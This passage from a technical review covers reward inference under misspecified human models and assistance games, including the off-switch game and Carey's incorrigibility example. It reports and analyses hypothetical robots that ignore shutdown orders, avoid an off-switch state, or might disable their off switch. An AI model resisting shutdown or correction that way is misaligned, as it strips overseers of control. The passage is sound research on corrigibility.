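Freedman and colleagues tested how much such errors matter in four simulated gridworlds with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route from their list of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. They measured the robot's *regret*, the reward it lost by using its own list instead of the person's.

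| Could the person have shown the best route? | The robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the person's options and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options and others | −0.001 |
| No | All the person's options and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's options and others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong list usually did no harm. But in the last row the regret once reached 24.7. This can happen when the person picks the better of two bad routes and every other route on the robot's list is better than the one they picked, because the robot then infers that the person wanted a long route through lava.

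The averages in the first rows are near zero partly because some losses and gains cancel. If the person would show the same route from either list, exchanging the two lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is exactly zero when both arrangements are equally likely. But people's blind spots are not random. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

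Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list of options that is too long rather than too short. This makes the worst case less likely, but it would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot mistakenly included a packet the shopper hadn't seen.

### The wrong kind of mistake

A designer who specifies the right options may still be wrong about how people fail to choose the best one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with one bias at a time. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated their control over chance events, and others gave extra weight to losses. The researchers then had a learner update on this behaviour and scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores were better.

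When the learner knew the bias, the bias often made the reward function easier to infer. In one simulation, a driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead and had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the learner scored 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing among four equally likely candidates. The driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. That difference in behaviour lowered the score to 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four candidates to two.

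When the learner instead assumed Boltzmann rationality for everyone, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, because a learner can become confident in the wrong answer. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes they considered both concludes that they value the two about equally. In one test with 64 equally likely candidates, the prior has a log loss of 4.16, while a learner that gives the true candidate a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9. In these simulations, the wrong assumption about people's mistakes harmed the learner's inferences far more than the mistakes themselves did.

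However, the learner didn't need an exact model. It often still did much better than with the Boltzmann rule when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because scoring the learner on real people would require knowing their true reward functions. Real people have several biases at once, some of which nobody has described, so the right type of bias may be harder to identify outside a simulation.

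### A guarantee and a counterexample

If an approximate model can be enough, the designer would like to know how approximate it may be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look for a general limit on the error. Their learner estimates a list of numbers $\theta$ that determine the reward function, such as the value of reaching a goal, by choosing the values that make the observed behaviour most probable. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the assumed rule for how people act and $\pi^*$ the real one. The error in the rule is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

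$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a) \ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

averaged over the situations the person meets. It is zero if the two rules give every action the same probability.

The negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed rule, any set of observations and any tolerance, however small, there is a real rule within that tolerance for which the squared error in $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible. Each observed action is the one the real rule makes most likely, so the result doesn't depend on unusual observations.

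In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with $\theta$ near 1 prefer high numbers, and people with $\theta$ near 0 prefer low ones. The person picks 1, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a $\theta$ near 1. But suppose that only people with $\theta$ below 0.001 are irrationally attracted to a tiny interval around 1, which makes their probability density there a billion times higher. Then the person's true $\theta$ could be near 0. If the interval is narrow enough, its total probability is still tiny, so the actual choice rule is almost identical to the Boltzmann rule. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the actions the learner happened to observe.

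Their positive result excludes such cases by assuming *strong log-concavity*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. They also assume that a single value of $\theta$ fits the data best under the real rule. Then the inferred value $\tilde\theta$ and the true value $\theta^*$ satisfy

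$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$$

where both rules are evaluated at $\theta^*$ and the average on the left is over possible sets of observations. With unlimited data, the reason is short. Under the assumed rule, $\theta^*$ fits the behaviour worse than the real rule does by exactly $D$. No value of $\theta$ can fit better than the real rule, so $\tilde\theta$ beats $\theta^*$ by at most $D$. But the fit drops by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from $\tilde\theta$, so $\theta^*$ can't be far away.

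Suppose a guest's true utility for tea exceeds their utility for coffee by 2.2. A designer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ expects this guest to ask for tea 90% of the time, but the guest asks for it only 80% of the time because they sometimes order whatever their host is drinking. With enough visits, the learner's estimate of the gap converges to $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, which is too low by 0.8. The divergence is 0.044. If the designer allows only gaps of up to 3 in either direction, $c$ is about 0.045, and the theorem's bound on the error is 1.4. If the designer allows gaps of up to 10, the actual error is still 0.8, but $c$ falls to about 0.000045 and the bound rises to 44, which is useless because the candidate gaps differ by at most 20.

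The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the bound on the error itself by about 30%. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when the person misjudges how the world works or discounts the future at a different rate from the one assumed. These bounds show that the divergence shrinks with the bias, but their constants can be huge. In their gridworlds, the bound for misjudging the world is about 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs about where a move will lead.

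In simulations the errors were much smaller. In one, a person crossed an 8 × 4 grid to a goal worth 3, which the learner knew only to be worth between 1 and 4. A closer stopping place was worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated person underestimated this chance of slipping, or cared too little about later rewards, by varying amounts. In all three layouts, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner inferred the pad's position from a simulated player who either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning the game.

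They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's assumed rule from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred position fell smoothly. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, so the learner had few ways to go wrong. They also improved the assumed rule by mixing in the correct one, which a designer couldn't do without already having it.

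### When any error is too much

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It assumes that the learner sees the person's entire policy, so none of the error comes from a lack of data. The learner assumes a behaviour model $f$, but the person actually follows $g$. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and returns some $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$.

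They call $f$ *$\epsilon$-robust* to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\epsilon$.
- Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance is also at most $\epsilon$, so the learner would do well if its model were right.
- The model $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces.
- The two models differ.

The result depends on how one measures distance. Skalse and Abate use STARC, a measure that is meant to be small only if it would be safe to maximise one reward function in place of the other. It removes the parts of each reward function that make no difference to how policies compare, rescales the rest to a standard size, and takes half the distance between the results. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.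 Most pairs are close to 0.5 apart, so it is a very weak guarantee that the learned reward function is within 0.5 of the true one.

By this measure, no continuous behaviour model is robust to small changes in the observed policy, for any $\epsilon$ below 1. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward function cause only small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. For example, a guest who prefers tea by 0.02 asks for it 50.5% of the time, while a guest who prefers coffee by 0.02 asks for tea 49.5% of the time. A one-percentage-point change in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference, which puts the two reward functions at distance 1.

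The guest in this example hardly cares which drink they get, and requiring every candidate reward function to have some minimum size wouldn't rule out such faint preferences. A reward function can have large values that cancel out over time and still represent only a faint preference.

### A small error in the discount rate

Such cancelling numbers also make learners sensitive to errors in $\gamma$, the *discount rate* applied to later rewards. Skalse and Abate give an example with three places, here called home, a café and a station. A person at home can go straight to the station or stop at the café first. The designer assumes that $\gamma$ is 0.98, but it is really 0.99. The person usually goes straight to the station, and the learner considers two reward functions:

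| | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to station | 1 | 1 |
| Home to café | 0 | −980 |
| Café to station | 0 | 1,000 |
| Value of going via the café, $\gamma = 0.98$ | 0 | −980 + 0.98 × 1,000 = 0 |
| Value of going via the café, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0 | −980 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10 |

At the assumed rate, both functions make the café route worth 0 and the direct route worth 1. They therefore predict the same behaviour, and the learner has no evidence against $R_2$. At the real rate, $R_2$ makes the café route better by 9. Reducing the error in $\gamma$ would not remove the problem, because larger numbers in the last column could offset the reduction.

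Under the general theorem, none of the usual behaviour models is $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5 if the assumed and real discount rates differ at all. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next. The 0.5 comes from pairs of reward functions that explain the same behaviour but rank policies in almost opposite orders. Any single inferred reward function must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of the pair.

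The same is true if the designer is wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose the designer thinks a floor is slippery, so that someone who steps right is equally likely to go straight right, right and up, or right and down. One reward function gives 1 for each of these results. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1, so the two predict the same behaviour on a slippery floor. But if the floor is dry and every step right goes straight, the first function gives that step 1 and the second gives it −1.

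By contrast, a wrong temperature $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model only rescales the inferred reward function, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved this, and the same holds for the weight on unpredictability in the maximum-entropy model. The result assumes that a single temperature applies to every choice. If people are careless about some choices and careful about others, using one $\beta$ for both will distort the comparison between them.

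### Why the conclusions differ

Hong and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong discount rate leads to a small error, while Skalse and Abate prove that it can lead to a very large one. The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of candidates. In the café example, subtracting $0.98x$ from the first leg and adding $x$ to the second doesn't change the predicted behaviour, so all values of $x$ fit equally well. Strong log-concavity rules this out. If the fit is flat in some direction, $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

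Hong and colleagues assume that a single $\theta$ fits best, an assumption they call "rather strong". They made it to separate the effect of a wrong model from the ambiguity that exists even with the right one. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that nobody has established whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

The papers also count different things as errors. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers in $\theta$. By that standard, doubling every utility is a large error, although it changes no ranking, and inferring a 0.02 preference for coffee when the person has a 0.02 preference for tea is a tiny one. STARC counts the doubling as no error and the reversed preference as a large one. It is the better guide to whether a robot will choose the right policy, but it treats a reversed preference as equally serious however much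 the person cares.

Finally, Hong and colleagues average over the data the person might produce, whereas a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to violate Skalse and Abate's definition. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might still do well for most reward functions, and that a narrower set of candidates might avoid their results. If the designer of the café learner allowed only rewards between −1 and 1, $x$ could be at most about 1, and an error of 0.01 in the discount rate would shift the comparison by at most about 0.01. But the narrower set must still contain the true reward function. The optimistic theorem therefore suits a designer who knows the form of the reward function and needs to estimate only a few numbers. A neural network that can represent almost any reward function is closer to the pessimistic case.

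Where the robot uses what it learns also matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with a correct model, the remaining ambiguity does no harm while the robot stays in the environment where it learned, but nothing guarantees good behaviour elsewhere. The same is roughly true of a Boltzmann learner with a wrong discount rate. The person's choice frequencies determine how much worse each action is than the best one, and the learner reproduces these differences exactly. If it then plans in the same environment with the same wrong rate, its best action is the one the person takes most often, so it could do as well by copying the person. The robot goes wrong when it corrects the rate or moves to a new environment.

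### Results since 2025

Recent work mostly tries to narrow the set of candidate utility functions or to measure the harm that errors cause. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which it observes an expert. Earlier papers had shown that as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity about the expert's reward. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and prove that the loss from using the learned reward across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds of demonstrations. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

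They also extend these guarantees to experts who don't fit the assumed model, for instance because the model assumes the wrong temperature. The guarantees then hold with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the model's optimum. Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out this kind of proportional limit in general, but it is possible here because the setting is narrower. The features are known, and the learner knows how each environment works.

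*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) obtains a similar result for pairwise labels. The learner can't see everything that happened in each clip, so it fills in the rest using an imperfect model of the world. The error in the reward estimate has two parts, one from the limited number of labels and one from the learner's mistaken beliefs about the clips. More labels reduce the first part, but reducing the second requires a better model.

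When the person holds the mistaken beliefs, the learner may be able to correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers an evaluator who rates pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. The learner can sometimes still recover the right scores, but only if it knows what the evaluator believed about each piece. Without that knowledge, it may still infer the wrong utility. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes reward inference as potentially "highly brittle" when the behaviour model is wrong. It cites Skalse and Abate for this, and also Hong and colleagues, although Hong and colleagues were optimistic overall.

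## Assistance games and the model of the human

The people in these experiments mostly behaved as though nobody was learning from them. Someone who knows that a robot is trying to help can also demonstrate things on purpose, answer questions and stop the robot when it goes wrong. One possible defence of value learning is therefore that a wrong likelihood may matter less if the person can notice and correct the robot's misunderstanding.

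### A shared reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game for studying this kind of help, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and at every step both receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions. The parameter $\theta$ specifies whatever the designer left open in the reward function, such as how much the human values paperclips compared with staples. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$, but each player sees the other's actions. Since they have the same reward, the robot gains by learning $\theta$ and the human gains by revealing it.

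When the human acts, the robot updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid s, a^H) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The human's policy $\pi^H$ gives the probability of each action for each value of $\theta$, so it is the likelihood. The definition of the game covers what the players want and know, but doesn't include this policy. To infer $\theta$, the robot needs the whole policy, including what the human would have done if $\theta$ had been different.

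Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If the human makes two staples, the conclusion the robot should draw depends on the values of $\theta$ for which the human would have made one of each instead.

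| The human makes one of each if | Robot's estimate of $\theta$ after two staples |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $\theta$ is between 0.446 and 0.554 | 0.22 |
| $\theta$ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.17 |

The first row describes an expert who acts as if alone, which is what inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes. The second describes a human who also considers what the robot will learn. If $\theta$ is 0.49, this human loses 0.02 at first by making one of each instead of two staples. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

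If the robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, the human does better by acting differently. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach the robot led to better results than expert demonstrations on every measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers to expect experienced users to depart from the robot's assumptions.

The second row comes from solving the game, which means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. The designer doesn't have to write $\pi^H$ by hand, because it follows from the rules of the game and the assumption that the human knows $\theta$ and plays their half of the best pair. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such solutions much faster to compute and removed the requirement that the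 human be rational. Without that requirement, the designer has to specify how the human behaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to follow the best pair of policies.

The designer therefore still has to specify the possible values of $\theta$, the form of $R$, the prior, and either a human policy or a rule for deriving one, so one could see the assistance game as more a statement of the problem than a solution. The game also doesn't model people who are still finding out what they like, because the human knows $\theta$ from the first move.

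### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small assistance game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

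Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops every bad action. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1 - e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e$$

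This is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.4. The robot can't see the real error rate, so its choice depends on the rate the designer assumed.

| Assumed error rate | Real error rate | What the robot does | Real expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Waits | 5.5 |
| 5% | 45% | Waits | 1.5 |
| 45% | 5% | Acts | 2 |
| 45% | 45% | Acts | 2 |

In the third row, a competent human could have raised the expected utility to 5.5 but never got the chance. The robot also never sees the good decisions that would have shown that its assumption was wrong.

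The threshold follows from Bayes' rule. If the human orders the robot to stop, the probability that the action was good falls from 0.6 to

$$\frac{0.6e}{0.6e + 0.4(1 - e)}$$

At $e = 0.4$ this is exactly one half, and acting is worth 0. The robot waits only if an order to stop would change its decision. With these stakes, a robot that assigns probability $p > 1/2$ to the action being good waits only if $e$ is below $1 - p$. A robot that is 95% sure waits only if it believes that the human errs less than 5% of the time.

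Sometimes this is what people would want. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot applies the same reasoning to any adult whom the designer has modelled as unreliable.

The main theorem shows that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, it has no reason to wait for a human who might err. It also has no reason to wait if it thinks the human's decision is unrelated to the action's value.

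Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a designer who responds by making the robot very uncertain makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduced the value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

They also examine a human who follows the Boltzmann formula, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If this human errs 40% of the time when the action is worth plus or minus 10, the formula implies an error rate of only 1.7% at plus or minus 100. This may be too optimistic, since high-stakes decisions are often harder to understand. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) instead models an irrational human as minimising utility, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic.

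In this game, the robot can learn about the action only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. This possibility is related to the objection called fully updated deference.

### When the robot has the wrong reward function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecified models to future work. Carey (2017) studied them in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, using an example in which a programmer gets a sign wrong.

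The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. In 10% of cases the programmer types $2 + 52\theta$ by mistake, so the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. The human can order the robot to shut down partway through, which would give a reward of 0, but the robot carries on. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and $\theta = 1$. These cases lower the expected reward by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the others.

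The robot carries on because it interprets the order to shut down as a slip. It assumes that the human gives the best order at least 99% of the time, and according to its faulty function, carrying on is best for both values of $\theta$. The slip is equally unlikely under both values, so the robot learns nothing about $\theta$ from the order, however often the human repeats it. Carey points out that the earlier theorems assume the robot has the correct posterior over $\theta$, which this robot doesn't.

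One remedy is to include the correct formula among the candidates. Suppose the robot assigned 1% probability to the correct formula and assumed that humans give the wrong order 0.5% of the time. A single order to shut down would raise the probability of the correct formula with $\theta = 1$ from 0.5% to about 50%. Carrying on would then be worth about −11, so the robot would obey. But this works only for errors that the designer thought of. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no realistic system could do the necessary calculations.

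Carey also tries programming the robot to obey every shutdown order regardless of its beliefs. This works as long as the robot has to pass through a state where the human can press the button, but the faulty robot avoids that state if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it works properly. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have expected from carrying on, the robot is indifferent, so its behaviour depends on small side effects. It keeps the button if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but gets rid of it if the parts have some other use.

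Checking the human model against behaviour doesn't catch every mistake either. Carey considers a robot that follows instructions for a while and acts on its own only if its model has predicted those instructions well. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it represents both as "action a". It sees the human choose "a" every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then performs the bad version for ever.

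People want an off switch for cases where the rest of the system has gone wrong. Carey's example is therefore relevant, even though a sign error is a crude mistake and Carey chose payoffs that make its consequences severe. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with a slight incentive to keep it.

### People who can't compare the options

The robot may also mistake a reasonable person for an unreliable one. In the version of the off-switch game that Benavoli and colleagues studied, the human first sends the robot a set of pairwise choices between options. The robot infers a utility function from these choices and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to the human. The robot's likelihood assumes that the human sees each option's utility with random noise added, and that both players know how large the noise is.

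*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) first proved the main result in this setting, that a robot with no uncertainty about the utilities never defers to a human who sometimes errs. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 such games with 30 noisy choices in each. Robots that used only a single best guess about the utilities, as a chatbot's reward model does, never deferred, while robots that kept even approximate probabilities sometimes did.

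Apart from noise, people can choose inconsistently because they care about two things and have no fixed way of trading them off. Suppose flat A beats flat B by 3 on location, and B beats A by 3 on comfort. Each time the person chooses, they give location a weight that varies around 0.6, and comfort gets the rest. They pick A when the weight on location is above 0.5, and B otherwise. If that weight is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, they pick A about 84% of the time.

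A robot that assumes a single utility function would interpret the other 16% as mistakes, although the person made none. If it used this error rate in the off-switch game above, it would stop deferring once it was more than 84% sure of its own choice. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions. They prove that, with this change, deferring to a rational human is again never worse than acting alone.

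This remedy replaces one human model with another that also rests on assumptions. The robot still has to know the form of the noise. Benavoli and colleagues concede that their guarantees fail if the human and the robot have different beliefs about the world, as when a labeller expects a car to go over a cliff and the robot knows that it won't. If asking carries even a small penalty, a robot that is certain of the utilities won't defer even to a perfect human.

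### When people act in order to be understood

The robot's model of the human can also leave the human unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one, then the robot adds one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

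Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for shape A, and assumes that the human builds as if alone. Someone who wants A would place a block at the side, while someone who wants B would place it at the side half the time. If the human places a block at the side, the probability of A rises only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B. If the human puts a block on top, the robot becomes certain of B and completes it from the other side. A human who wants A can do nothing to get it, and assuming a more rational human doesn't help.

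Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the robot assume that the human chooses moves to be informative. Someone who wants B can start with either block, so they lose nothing by always starting with the one on top. Starting with the block at the side then signals that the human wants A. The robot derives this convention by modelling a human who anticipates how a simpler robot would respond. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning leads to the best possible pair of policies in games where the human loses nothing by signalling.

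Whether this robot does better depends on whether people follow the convention. The average rewards below assume that one person in five wants shape A.

| | Humans who build as if alone | Humans who signal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that assumes they build as if alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot that assumes they signal | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The second robot is better for people who signal. It is worse for people who don't, because it builds the wrong shape for half of those who want B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of objection that their robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control even if its model is inaccurate. This is true in the example, since people can get either shape once they know the convention, but they have to learn it first, perhaps by getting a few wrong shapes. The proof also assumes that the human is almost perfectly rational and acts on even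 tiny advantages.

### An assistant with no model of the human

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses no likelihood. In its game, the human and the assistant interact over many rounds, and the human's preference can change between rounds. In each round the human acts, the assistant responds, and then both see the reward they earned. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and learns by trial and error which response earns the most, so it needs no prior over preferences and no theory of why the human acted.

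The human has to do more, following a prescribed algorithm that uses their past preferences to work out a good joint plan, and changing plans rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% ($1 - 1/e$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They approach this level faster if they agree on a code beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

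The assistant doesn't need a human model because it sees the true reward after every round. An assistant for real people would need a source for that reward. If the human reports it, the report is another human action, and treating it as the true reward repeats Everitt and Hutter's assumption that the chess judge is always right. The guarantee also depends on the human following the algorithm, so an assumption about human behaviour remains, although the assistant never uses it to interpret anything.

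### How much a correction can repair

A robot interprets corrections using the same likelihood as its other observations, so whether corrections help depends on how that likelihood is wrong. Suppose the off-switch robot that assumes a 45% error rate can ask the human three times at no cost and treats the answers as independent. Three orders to stop would lower its probability that the action is good from 0.6 to 0.45, enough to make it stop. The robot calculates an expected value of 2.12 for asking three times and stopping only if all three answers are "stop", slightly more than for acting at once. It therefore asks, and a human who actually errs only 5% of the time can usually prevent a bad action.

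If the robot assumed an error rate of 50%, no number of orders would make any difference, and the same is true of Carey's robot with the wrong sign. Repetition can also mislead the robot, because someone who has misunderstood the plan will probably give the same wrong answer three times, and the robot counts it as three separate pieces of evidence.

In an experiment in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), people successfully corrected an assistant that was helping them build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the plan for the house, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, too many to update a separate probability for each. Instead, a neural network learns to predict the plan by playing many games with a simulated human whose plan is available during training. The simulated human takes the place of an explicit formula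 for the likelihood, because the network learns which plans go with that human's actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans with recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. The prediction errors for three of the simulated humans, with people building alone, show how much the choice of human model matters.

| Simulated human | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
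|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, with random noise | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions far worse than the other two and built much faster than real people. The second predicted individual actions best, but it fell behind as its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the third to train their assistant.

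When real people tested the assistant, they needed significantly fewer building actions than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, for example in a wall that was too high, the assistant often removed the remaining wrong blocks.

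This is good evidence that an approximate human model can be enough, but the task made corrections easy to interpret. A misplaced block is visible at once, and under almost any sensible model of a builder, breaking a block is evidence that it doesn't belong. The assistant could also represent every possible plan, so its candidates always included the right answer, unlike those of Carey's robot.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a particular task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would have the real task. But the chatbot would learn to interpret people from the simulated user, so it could misread real users who hint at things the simulated user states outright.

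## Learning the likelihood from people whose goals are known

The house-building assistant learned to interpret people from a simulated builder whose plan was available during training. A designer could do the same with real people if somebody already knew their goals. A program would learn how these people's behaviour is connected to their reward functions, then use that to interpret people whose goals are unknown, so the designer wouldn't have to write a likelihood by hand.

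### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people. Their behaviour model is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what a person with that reward function would do. They first hold the known reward functions fixed and adjust the network until it predicts people's behaviour:

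$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\, L\big(f_\theta(w, R_{\text{known}}),\, \pi_{\text{known}}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ its adjustable numbers, $w$ the map, $\pi$ a person's policy and $L$ the prediction error. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network predicts the behaviour of someone new:

$$\hat R = \arg\min_R\, L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(w, R),\, \pi\big)$$

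The method assumes that people plan the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

They also tried to do without known rewards. This requires some other assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows, so they assumed that people are close to optimal. They trained the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the reward functions together to fit people's behaviour.

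The simulated people moved around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, one looked only a few steps ahead, two were tempted by small nearby rewards, and two misjudged how often a move would fail to go as intended. Each also had a version that made random errors. The table gives the share of the available reward that a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward function, averaged over the six kinds of people.

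| How the learner models people | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from optimal planning and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| Network that adjusts with no starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Network fixed to optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network fixed to Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Exact calculation of optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

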